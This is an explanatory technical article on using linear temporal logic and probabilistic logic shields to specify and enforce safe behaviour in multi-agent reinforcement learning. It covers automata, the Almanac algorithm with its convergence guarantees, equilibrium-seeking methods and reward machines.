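# Temporal logic specifications for multi-agent reinforcement learning, compared with probabilistic logic shields

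## Background: learning agents, temporal formulas and probabilistic rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where the outcome for each depends on the actions of all.

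Rewards alone are a poor way to state some requirements. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor too narrow for both. They should never collide, and a robot that requests the corridor should eventually get it. A designer can penalize every collision, but ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a penalty cannot rule out collisions during training, because the agents must try bad actions to learn their penalties. The second requirement links a request to a later event, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action does not capture that link.

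Some researchers specify agents' behavior in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language whose formulas describe whole histories, for example that one event never happens or that another always follows a given event. Others use probabilistic logic programs, which combine if-then rules with facts that hold only with some probability. In practice, researchers mostly use these programs to judge the next action rather than the whole history.

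### Markov games

The usual model for agents that act at the same time is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It dates from Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953, according to *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Michael Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994 as a generalisation of the Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model, according to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

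In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) define a finite Markov game as a tuple (N, S, A, T, γ, R). N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and A gives each agent a finite set of actions. At every time step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the tuple of their choices is the joint action. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. R contains one reward function per agent, which may depend on all agents' actions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

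A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and a joint policy is one policy per agent. These policies are memoryless, meaning that they depend only on the current state. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1. Each agent tries to maximize its expected return. Because that return also depends on the other agents' policies, an agent generally has no single best policy, only a best response to the policies the others use. A joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the rest is a Nash equilibrium.

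Learning makes this dependence worse. Suppose robot B currently waits at the corridor nine times out of ten. If robot A drives in, it collides with probability 0.1, so it may well learn that driving in is worthwhile. But B is learning too, and if it comes to drive in six times out of ten, the same action by A in the same state leads to a collision with probability 0.6, even though the corridor and the rules of the game have not changed. This is called non-stationarity. Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that several agents learning at once break this assumption.

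One solution is to treat the whole team as a single agent that picks joint actions, but N agents with m actions each have mᴺ joint actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 9,765,625 joint actions. A central learner may also rely on information that the individual robots lack once deployed. In independent learning, by contrast, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This is simple and scales well, but it suffers from non-stationarity.

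### Linear temporal logic

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for proving programs correct. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, had in mind programs such as operating systems, which should run forever. Proving such a program correct means showing that certain conditions hold throughout its run and that certain events always lead to others, since there is no final output to check.

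An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence of states. The designer chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "collide", "request" and "grant", and a labelling function that records which of them are true in each state. Formulas combine these propositions using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and two temporal operators, "next" (X) and "until" (U). Other connectives, such as "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), can be defined from "and" and "not". "Eventually φ" (F φ) abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" (G φ) abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Some authors write X, F and G as ○, ◇ and □.

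| Formula | Read aloud | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the following step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later step |

A formula holds for a trace when it is true at the first step. Consider this one from the corridor, for a single robot's requests:

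| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | request | request | grant | none |

The formula G ¬collide reads "always, not collide". The proposition "collide" appears at no step, so the formula holds.

The formula G (request → F grant) means "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant". It is easiest to check from the inside out. "Eventually grant" is true at steps 0 to 3 and false from step 4 on. The implication "if request, then eventually grant" is true at steps 1 and 2, because the requests there are followed by a grant at step 3. It is also true at every other step, because there is no request at those steps. The formula therefore holds. It would fail if there were another request at step 6, since no grant follows.

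A single grant at step 3 is enough for both earlier requests, because this formula does not require a separate grant for each request. It also sets no deadline, so a grant after a million steps would also satisfy it. Pnueli explicitly set aside the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

### Safety, liveness and traces that end

Of the two corridor formulas, only G ¬collide can be shown to be violated after finitely many steps. A collision at step 7 violates it whatever happens later, whereas an unanswered request might still be granted.

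Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this difference by treating a property as a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued to satisfy the property. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued to satisfy it. The request formula is a liveness property because a grant at the next step, with no further requests, satisfies it after any finite beginning. Alpern and Schneider's examples are close to the corridor. Mutual exclusion, where two processes never occupy a critical section together, is a safety property, and guaranteed service is a liveness property.

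Many useful properties are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. "The robot waits until it gets a grant" fails at an identifiable moment if the robot moves too early. It also fails if the grant never comes, but no finite part of the run can show this. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The technical meaning of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. Suppose the designer gives the corridor a deadline by requiring G (request → (grant ∨ X grant)), so that each request is granted at once or at the next step. This still sounds like a requirement for good service, but it is a safety property because two steps are enough to show a violation. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, which makes it practical to enforce while the system runs. A monitor can catch a bad prefix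 as it forms, whereas no finite observation can prove that a liveness property has been violated.

Training runs usually end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, the variant in which traces are finite. The syntax is unchanged, but some meanings change. "Eventually" now means before the trace is over. "Next φ" requires a next step to exist, so at the last step it is false for every φ. The request formula now means that every request gets its grant before the end, so a run that stops with a request still open violates it.

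On an infinite trace, G F φ, "always eventually φ", means that φ keeps recurring forever, so a designer can use it to specify that a robot should keep visiting a room. On a finite trace, G F φ means only that φ is true at the last step, and so does F G φ, "eventually always φ". If a designer copies the patrol formula from an infinite setting into training with fixed-length episodes, the robot can satisfy it just by being in the right room at the last step.

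### From a formula to an automaton

The inside-out check above needed the entire trace, but a learning agent has only the trace so far. An automaton solves this by tracking the part of the past that matters to the formula.

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet of letters, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. One state is the starting state, and some states are accepting. Here a letter is the set of propositions true at one time step. A trace satisfies a safety formula as long as the automaton, reading the trace letter by letter, never leaves the accepting states.

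The automaton for G ¬collide has two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact", the only accepting state, and stays there as long as no collision occurs. A collision moves it to "broken", where it remains whatever letter comes next, because a trace that begins with a bad prefix violates the formula however it continues.

The formula with the deadline needs a third state. From "idle", a request without an immediate grant leads to "waiting". From "waiting", a grant leads back to "idle", and a step without one leads to "broken". The automaton's state now records whether a request is pending, which the corridor itself may not show. A memoryless policy that sees only the robots' positions cannot act on this information, but the designer can make it available by adding the automaton's state to the state of the game. Hammond and colleagues build their method on such a combination, called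 a product game.

Letters can include actions as well as propositions about the state, which matters when there are several agents. In a small grid example, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues forbid certain joint actions when two agents stand on neighbouring cells. For instance, the first agent may not stay where it is while the second moves left towards it. Each action is harmless on its own, but together they cause a collision.

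A formula can be translated into an automaton automatically, but the automaton may be very large. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes of a safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. This is the worst case, and the automata for the corridor formulas above are far smaller. Liveness formulas need a different kind of automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Hammond and colleagues use one type, limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can encode any LTL formula.

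Automata can also be used to write specifications directly, and on finite traces they can express more than LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has an even number of steps", which no LTLf formula can express but an automaton can check by alternating between two states at each step.

### Probabilistic logic programs

So far, we have treated "collide" and "request" as either true or false, but a robot with a noisy camera can seldom be certain which they are. ProbLog extends the logic programming language Prolog with probabilities, which makes it possible to reason from uncertain facts.

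A ProbLog program consists of facts and clauses. A probabilistic fact carries its probability in front, and a clause is a rule with its conclusion on the left of the sign ":-" and its conditions on the right. The language's own tutorial, ProbLog's *Tossing coins*, uses one fair coin and one biased coin:

```
0.5::heads1.
0.6::heads2.
someHeads :- heads1.
someHeads :- heads2.
```

The two clauses together mean that "someHeads" is true if at least one of the two coins lands on heads. To find its probability, we list every possible world, meaning every way the probabilistic facts can turn out. The facts are independent, so the probability of a world is the product of p for each true fact and 1 − p for each false one.

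| heads1 | heads2 | Probability of this world | someHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | true |
| true | false | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | true |
| false | true | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | true |
| false | false | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | false |

The query "someHeads" is true in the first three worlds, so its probability is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Conditional queries use the same table. Suppose we learn that the coins did not both land on heads. That rules out the first world and leaves a total weight of 0.7. Of the remaining worlds, only the second has the first coin showing heads, so the probability of that outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.286. In general, the probability of a query given some evidence is the weight of the worlds where both are true, divided by the weight of the worlds where the evidence is true.

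Probabilistic logic programs assume that their probabilistic facts are independent. If two cameras both fail in fog, their failures are dependent, and a program that lists them as separate facts will produce overconfident probabilities. Making fog its own fact, with clauses connecting it to each camera, corrects this.

An annotated disjunction, such as `0.7::act(wait); 0.3::act(go).`, lists mutually exclusive alternatives with their probabilities. If the probabilities add up to one, exactly one alternative is true in each world. A policy in a given state has this form, so a program can include the agent's policy alongside facts about its surroundings.

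*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) calculates how safe it is for a car to accelerate. Based on the car's sensors, the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.8. One rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, and another defines "safe" as the absence of a crash. The probability of a crash if the car accelerates is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the conditional query "safe, given that the car accelerates" returns 0.28.

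The worlds for two facts can be listed by hand, but each additional fact doubles their number, so twenty facts give over a million. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) describes how to avoid listing them by converting the program, the query and the evidence into one weighted Boolean formula and passing it to existing algorithms that add up the weights of its solutions.

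### Shields and the three uses of a specification

A specification in either language can affect a learning agent only if some mechanism connects the two. One such mechanism is the shield, which sits between agent and environment and blocks, replaces or reweights actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced it for a single learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They credit an earlier paper by Bloem and others with the idea of attaching a shield to an existing system to enforce safety properties while it runs.

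The shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or after the agent, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. In both positions, it is meant to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. The safety guarantee holds during both training and later use, regardless of how quickly the agent learns.

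To give such a guarantee, the shield has to plan ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car is heading for a cliff, and an automaton for "never go over the edge" registers the violation only when the car goes over, which is too late to brake. The shield must therefore keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable. This requires the designer to supply a model of how the environment responds, along with the safety formula. The model may be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do. An algorithm then computes the shield from the formula and the model before learning starts, by solving a game between the system and its environment.

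A shield of this sort is one of three ways to use a specification, and the differences show most clearly with a risky action.

Agents can treat the specification as a goal to maximise. Hammond and colleagues assign weights to several LTL formulas and look for the joint policy with the highest weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. The agents need no model of the environment, and they can pursue liveness as well as safety. But nothing stops them from taking risky actions, and they will do so often early in training because they have to try these actions to learn that they lower the score.

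The specification can be a hard filter, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, which stops risky actions from reaching the environment, provided its model is right. Besides needing a model, the shield must classify every action as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic when sensors are noisy and safety is a matter of degree. For example, accelerating with an estimated safety of 0.28 is neither safe nor unsafe, but a hard filter must classify it as one or the other.

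The specification can also reweight the agent's choices. Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield multiplies the probability of each action by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to one. Risky actions become less likely but remain possible. Chatterji and Acar (2024), who extend the method to several agents in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider this partly an advantage because agents can still learn from the unsafe actions they take. They note that the method makes policies safer in expectation but does not guarantee safety at each step. The method also does not plan ahead as the cliff example requires. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that these shields typically look one or a few steps ahead, and that looking further within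 the logic program would again require a model of the environment and sharply increase the computation needed for each query.

The choice of specification language does not determine how a specification is used. Temporal formulas appear above both as goals and as filters. Given a probabilistic model of the environment, an algorithm can also use a temporal formula to compute how likely each action is to lead to a violation. The reweighting needs only a probability of safety for each action. Yang and colleagues say that a Bayesian network could have supplied that probability instead of ProbLog. They chose ProbLog because it handles planning problems conveniently and because gradients, the signals that train neural networks, can pass through it.

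## Almanac: learning to satisfy several temporal formulas at once

Before 2021, the learning methods that could handle any LTL formula worked with one agent and one formula at a time. Hammond and colleagues extended them to several agents and several formulas with Almanac (Automaton/Logic Multi-Agent Natural Actor-Critic).

Given formulas φ₁, …, φₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ, Almanac searches for the joint policy that maximises

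w₁ · Pr(φ₁) + w₂ · Pr(φ₂) + … + wₘ · Pr(φₘ),

where Pr(φⱼ) is the probability that a run satisfies φⱼ when all agents follow the joint policy. Every agent maximises this same sum, so the agents form a team.

Maximising a weighted sum of the formulas' satisfaction probabilities is different from joining the formulas with "and". Suppose two robots each carry a parcel, and the formulas are "robot 1 eventually delivers" and "robot 2 eventually delivers". One joint policy delivers both parcels with probability 0.4 and otherwise delivers neither. Another always delivers exactly one parcel, and each robot is equally likely to deliver it. If the weights add up to 1, the first policy scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, whatever the weights are. But if the designer joins the formulas with "and", the first policy still scores 0.4 and the second scores 0. Hammond and colleagues make the same point with an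 abstract example, and they don't consider either choice more natural.

The sum also lets agents trade safety for other goals. Suppose "never collide" and "eventually deliver" each have weight 0.5. A joint policy that never collides and delivers with probability 0.6 scores 0.8. One that avoids collisions with probability 0.85 and delivers with probability 0.9 scores 0.875, so Almanac would aim for the policy with a 15% chance of a collision. The ranking reverses only if the designer puts more than two thirds of the weight on "never collide".

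### Automata that can jump

Almanac translates each formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace only if it visits accepting states infinitely often while reading it. The request formula, G (request → F grant), needs only two states, "clear" and "pending". A request without an immediate grant moves the automaton from "clear" to "pending", and a grant moves it back. If "clear" is the accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the traces in which every request is eventually granted.

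The formula F G parked, "eventually the robot is parked for good", is harder because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express it. However long the robot has been parked, it may still drive off, so an automaton that only reads the past can't detect when the final stay has begun.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves the problem with a guess. It has an initial part and an accepting part, and it can jump from the first to the second without reading a letter. There is no way back, all accepting states lie in the accepting part, and everything apart from the jumps is deterministic. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the automaton for a formula of this shape. Applied to the parking robot, it has three states:

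| State | What happens there |
|---|---|
| "not yet" (start) | The automaton stays, whatever the robot does, until someone chooses to jump to "committed" |
| "committed" (accepting) | The automaton stays while the robot is parked and moves to "failed" as soon as it is not |
| "failed" | The automaton stays forever |

In Almanac, each automaton has a set of agents responsible for it, and these agents decide when to jump. The jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the game's. If a robot jumps too early and then moves, the run counts as a failure, even if the robot later parks for good. Hammond and colleagues show that such mistakes can only lower the measured probability of satisfaction, and that well-timed jumps make it equal to the true probability.

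Each state of the product game combines a state of the original game with the current state of every automaton. If the original game has 100 states, adding the three-state parking automaton and the two-state request automaton gives up to 600 product states. A memoryless policy in the product game corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original game.

Almanac never builds the product game explicitly. After each step, the program checks which propositions are true, updates each automaton, and stores only the current combination of automaton states. This avoids listing transitions that the agents never encounter. But the learning problem is no smaller, because the agents must still learn what to do in every combination that matters, and each additional formula multiplies the number of combinations.

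### Rewards that ignore speed

The agents now need rewards that favour visiting accepting states infinitely often. Giving a reward of 1 for each visit and discounting at every step as usual can favour the wrong policy. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, one action leads to an accepting state that the agent is certain to revisit every second step. The other action leads with some probability to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end.

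Suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.6 and the discount is 0.9. The certain action is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and the gamble is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent therefore learns to gamble, although the certain action would guarantee that the formula is satisfied. It does so because rewards come twice as often after a successful gamble, even though their frequency doesn't affect whether an LTL formula is satisfied.

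Almanac discounts only in accepting states. For each formula, an agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton is in an accepting state, and the discount there is a constant γ below 1. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount is 1, so time spent there costs nothing. A run's return then depends only on its number of accepting visits:

- If there are infinitely many, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).
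- If there are f visits, the return is (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ).

In the example above, the certain action is now worth 10 and the gamble still 6.

### How high the discount must be

Runs that violate the formula can still earn rewards, because they may pass through accepting states many times before they fail. For example, a robot that should patrol forever may complete several rounds and then break down. The discount γ must be high enough that such partial successes don't outweigh runs that satisfy the formula.

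Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and never reaches an accepting state on its failing runs. Policy B satisfies it with probability 0.6 but makes 10 accepting visits on every failing run. If we multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that a satisfying run counts as 1, policy A is worth 0.9 and policy B is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − γ¹⁰), which is 1 − 0.4γ¹⁰. Policy A is worth more only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.25, which means γ must be above about 0.87.

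| Discount γ | Value of A | Value of B | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | B |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | A |

At γ = 0.8, the learner chooses B, the worse policy, because B earns more reward, so more training would not help. As γ approaches 1, the value of B approaches its true satisfaction probability of 0.6.

Hammond and colleagues prove that a high enough γ always exists. In their proof, a policy with weighted satisfaction probability a beats a worse one with probability b if γᶠ exceeds (1 − a)/(1 − b), where f is the largest number of accepting visits on any failing run. With 1,000 such visits instead of 10, γ would have to be above 0.9986. The designer can't calculate this threshold in advance, because a, b and f all depend on the unknown game. There may also be no largest number of visits. If the patrolling robot has a 1% chance of breaking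 down each round, it can complete any number of rounds before it fails.

Voloshin and colleagues, who use the same discounting scheme for a single agent, avoid this last problem by working with the expected number of visits instead of the maximum. They prove that a policy's rescaled value differs from its true satisfaction probability by at most ln(1/γ) times the expected number of accepting visits on failing runs. The patrolling robot completes about 100 rounds on average before it breaks down, so the error is at most about 0.1 when γ is 0.999 and about 0.01 when γ is 0.9999. A designer can at least see from this bound how quickly the error shrinks as γ approaches 1, although the expected number of visits is also unknown beforehand.

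### Why the updates have to be patient

A discount of 1 outside accepting states can also let errors in value estimates persist indefinitely on a loop without rewards. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state or action from the estimated value of whatever comes next. Normally each such step applies a discount below 1, so errors shrink as they are passed along.

Hammond and colleagues work through a small case, which we can picture as a robot in front of a door. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or try the door, which opens with probability 0.1 and otherwise jams forever. The formula is "eventually get through", and γ is 0.9. Getting through is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so trying the door is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because it carries no penalty and the robot can still try the door afterwards.

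Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for each action, and its first two attempts happen to succeed. The estimate for trying the door rises to 1.45. The robot then waits five times. Each wait moves the estimate for waiting towards the highest estimate in the same state, the inflated 1.45, and after the fifth wait it has reached 1.036. Later attempts at the door mostly fail, and the estimate for trying it gradually returns to 1. But the estimate for waiting can never fall, because each update moves it towards the highest estimate in that state, which is never lower than the estimate for waiting itself. Waiting ends up with the higher estimate, so the robot waits forever and never satisfies the formula.

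*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) later analysed the underlying problem for single agents. The Bellman equation, which states how each state's value depends on the values of its successors, normally has exactly one solution. In a dead end without reward or discount, it only requires the state's value to equal itself, so any number satisfies it. If an algorithm settles on too high a value, the agent may choose to enter the dead end. Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, setting the value of every state in such dead ends to zero makes the solution unique. A follow-up, *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), points out that the usual convergence argument also needs a discount at every update, which this scheme does not apply.

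Almanac delays the updates. It keeps a list of the states visited since the last reward and updates them all at once, using what actually happened, when the agents either receive a reward or reach a state whose estimated value is zero. In the door example, the waiting steps stay on the list until the robot tries the door. If the door opens, their target is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and if it jams, their target is zero. A loop can no longer raise its own value, and every update that uses a later estimate now includes a factor of γ, so errors shrink again.

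This "patient" update relies on dead ends having an estimated value of exactly zero. In a table that starts at zero, they keep that value because no reward ever raises it. But when Almanac approximates values from shared features, an update to one state can shift the estimate for a dead end slightly away from zero. The published algorithm would then keep waiting until the episode ended, and the failed run would not lower the values of the states that led to the dead end.

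### Speed as a second objective

The door example also shows that correct values aren't always enough to make the robot act. Waiting and trying the door are both worth 1, so the patient values give the robot no reason to stop waiting. More generally, a policy never gets a higher patient value for being faster.

Almanac therefore learns a second, "hasty" value function with an ordinary discount at every step, which makes early rewards worth more. The agents first maximise the patient value, and use the hasty value only to choose between policies that tie on the patient one. They should therefore prefer a slow policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 to a fast one with 0.89. If the designer added the two values together instead, the agents could prefer the fast policy.

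Almanac improves the policies with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the two value functions, and each agent's actor uses these estimates to adjust the parameters of its policy. The actors follow the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. A plain gradient step changes the parameters in the direction that improves the objective fastest, but it can become very slow when large changes in the parameters barely affect the agent's behaviour.

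Almanac computes the natural gradient by regression, which avoids inverting the large matrix that a direct calculation would require. For each action, the critic estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Each agent then finds the coefficients that best predict these advantages from how its own action probabilities change with its parameters, and these coefficients are the natural gradient.

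The parts learn at different speeds, with the critic fastest so that the agents can treat its values as settled. The gradient for the patient objective is next, followed by the correction for the hasty one, with a penalty if that correction makes the patient fit worse. Each agent changes its policy only after these have converged, and then the cycle repeats.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hammond and colleagues prove that Almanac converges to within a certain distance of an optimum of the weighted sum. The distance is

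Σⱼ wⱼ · √eⱼ · Mⱼ / ((1 − γ) · Pⱼ).

Here eⱼ measures how badly the fitted coefficients predict the advantages for formula j, Mⱼ is the longest expected gap between two accepting visits, and Pⱼ is the probability that the optimal joint policy satisfies the formula. If the policies are stored in tables or in sufficiently large neural networks, eⱼ is zero and so is the distance.

The proof assumes that the game is finite, γ is above the threshold, and the learning rates decrease in the right proportions. The policies must vary smoothly with their parameters and start uniformly random. The agents must also be able to reach any product state from any other under every policy. Taken literally, this last assumption excludes the "broken" state of a safety automaton, which has no exit, although Almanac's random restarts do bring the agents back to the beginning.

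The result is also asymptotic. It describes the limit as training continues forever and gives no bound on how close the agents are to that limit after a given number of episodes. For LTL in general, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples.

The kind of optimum the agents reach depends on what each agent stores. With local parameters, each agent learns only its own policy, and the theorem guarantees a local optimum, where no agent can improve the team's score by changing its policy alone. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They pass safely with probability 0.7 if both keep left and 0.95 if both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide. Both keeping left is a local optimum because they would collide if only one robot switched to keeping right.

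With global parameters, every agent stores the policy for the whole team. The agents share a random seed, so they all draw the same joint action, and each carries out its own part. The theorem then guarantees a global optimum, such as both robots keeping right. This takes more memory and computation, because every agent has to learn about joint actions rather than just its own. The robots are also no longer really independent, since each runs a copy of the same central policy.

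A local optimum of this kind is a Markov perfect equilibrium of the product game, meaning a set of memoryless policies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. In the original game, where the policies use memory, it is a subgame perfect equilibrium. But all agents maximise the same sum, so the equilibrium only rules out improvements for the team, and a robot with its own interests might still deviate from its policy.

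### The experiments

Testing Almanac is difficult because a finite run can't show that a robot will keep patrolling forever. Hammond and colleagues therefore compared it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that calculates satisfaction probabilities from a complete description of the game. They tested games with 2 to 1,024 states, one to five agents and one or two formulas. For each combination, they generated ten random games, trained Almanac for 5,000 episodes, and measured how far its weighted satisfaction probability fell below the maximum possible.

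Across the 75 combinations with a result, the average shortfall ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.21. If the best joint policy satisfied a formula with probability 0.9, a typical result would be around 0.7. The shortfall doesn't clearly grow with the number of states or agents, and some of the largest shortfalls (0.54, 0.48 and 0.44) come from games with only two states.

The other 25 combinations have no result because PRISM could not finish within 16 gigabytes of memory and twelve hours. They include all the games with 1,024 states and, when there are two formulas, every game with four or five agents and more than 32 states. Almanac can run on these games, but nobody knows how well it did on them.

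These errors are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee correct behaviour after 5,000 episodes and so is little help in predicting the outcome of a training run of that length. The cause of the errors is unclear from the results and could be too little training, a poor local optimum or a discount below the threshold. It is also hard to judge how much the agents learned without the score of a simple baseline, such as a random policy. Hammond and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

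### When each agent has its own formula

Almanac's team objective makes the theory much easier because a team that maximises one sum can be treated as a single agent choosing joint actions, so an optimal joint policy always exists. If each agent instead tried to satisfy only its own formula, the designer would have to look for an equilibrium between competing objectives.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, illustrate the difference with four cars at an intersection. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, and their goal is to cross before it, so the four cars can't all succeed. The blue car's goal is to cross before the black car while staying a car length ahead of the green and orange cars. If the black car waits, the other three reach their goals, and a team that weighted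 the goals equally would choose this plan. But the blue car has to leave a gap behind it, and the black car can reach its own goal by pulling into that gap. The algorithm therefore rejects the plan because it isn't a Nash equilibrium, and settles on an equilibrium in which only the black and blue cars succeed.

The algorithm first trains joint policies cooperatively and ranks them by the average probability that an agent achieves its goal. It then checks whether the threat of punishment can make each policy stable. If one agent deviates, all the others punish it, and the algorithm calculates how much the deviating agent could still gain. To calculate this, it converts the agent's specification into a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards. If no agent can gain more than a small amount ε, the algorithm returns the policy together with the punishments.

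Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that any policy the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability, and they bound the number of samples this takes. This bound is possible because every run has a fixed maximum length and the specification language is simpler than LTL and cannot express that something should recur forever. The algorithm may return nothing. It needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited, and the number of component policies it trains grows exponentially with the number of agents.

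*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also gives each agent its own formula, along with a minimum or maximum probability of satisfying it. It uses LTLf, so each run is finite and an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if its automaton is in an accepting state. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfaction, so there is no need to choose a high enough γ.

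Finite runs also allow the result to be checked by sampling, which was not possible for Almanac. After 1,000 test runs, the measured frequency is within about 0.043 of the true probability with 95% confidence. In a game about harvesting apples, for example, one agent had to succeed with probability at least 0.8. Its average measured rate was 0.817, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.860, so the test doesn't show whether it met the requirement.

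Adalat and colleagues tested several learning algorithms on eight games. In six of them, the best agent under the best algorithm satisfied its formula more than 90% of the time. Only one algorithm, a form of Nash Q-learning, had a convergence proof. It finished only on a small repeated matrix game and ran out of time after 96 hours on all the others. In another game, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3. A calculation showed that the guard could reach at most about 0.18 in any approximate equilibrium, so more training would not have helped.

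Neither of these methods replaces Almanac for requirements that continue forever, such as an endless patrol. Adalat and colleagues leave infinite runs to future work. They also note that in some infinite games where several agents each try to reach their own target, it is still unknown whether even an approximate equilibrium always exists.

Almanac learns policies for a fixed set of formulas, so a new formula requires new training. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) aims to train agents that can follow formulas they have not seen, even when each agent observes only part of the environment. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, includes tasks in which a team receives a single formula and must work out which agent does what. Some existing methods could not be tested on these tasks because it was unclear how to split the team's formula into one for each agent.

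## Reward machines and automata for team tasks

Almanac accepts any LTL formula, but many team tasks do not require all of LTL. Tasks such as fetching, delivering and meeting eventually end, so an ordinary finite automaton can record whether the team has finished. Researchers who consider only tasks that end can divide the work among the agents in advance, or train a single network to carry out many tasks.

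### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an office robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in the state "no coffee". When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to "has coffee" and outputs 0. When the robot then reaches the office, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration in either state, the episode ends with a reward of 0.

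As in Almanac's product game, a memoryless policy is enough if it sees both the robot's position and the machine's state.

The machine can also speed up learning. Suppose the robot takes a step along the corridor without coffee. Because the learning algorithm has access to the whole machine, it can work out what reward the same step would have earned with coffee and update its estimates for both situations.

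A designer can write a reward machine by hand or derive it from an LTLf formula. Every LTLf formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, which becomes a reward machine if it outputs a reward of 1 on entering an accepting state. This works directly for formulas such as "eventually deliver", which stay satisfied once met. For "never collide", the reward must come at the last step because a later collision can still violate the formula.

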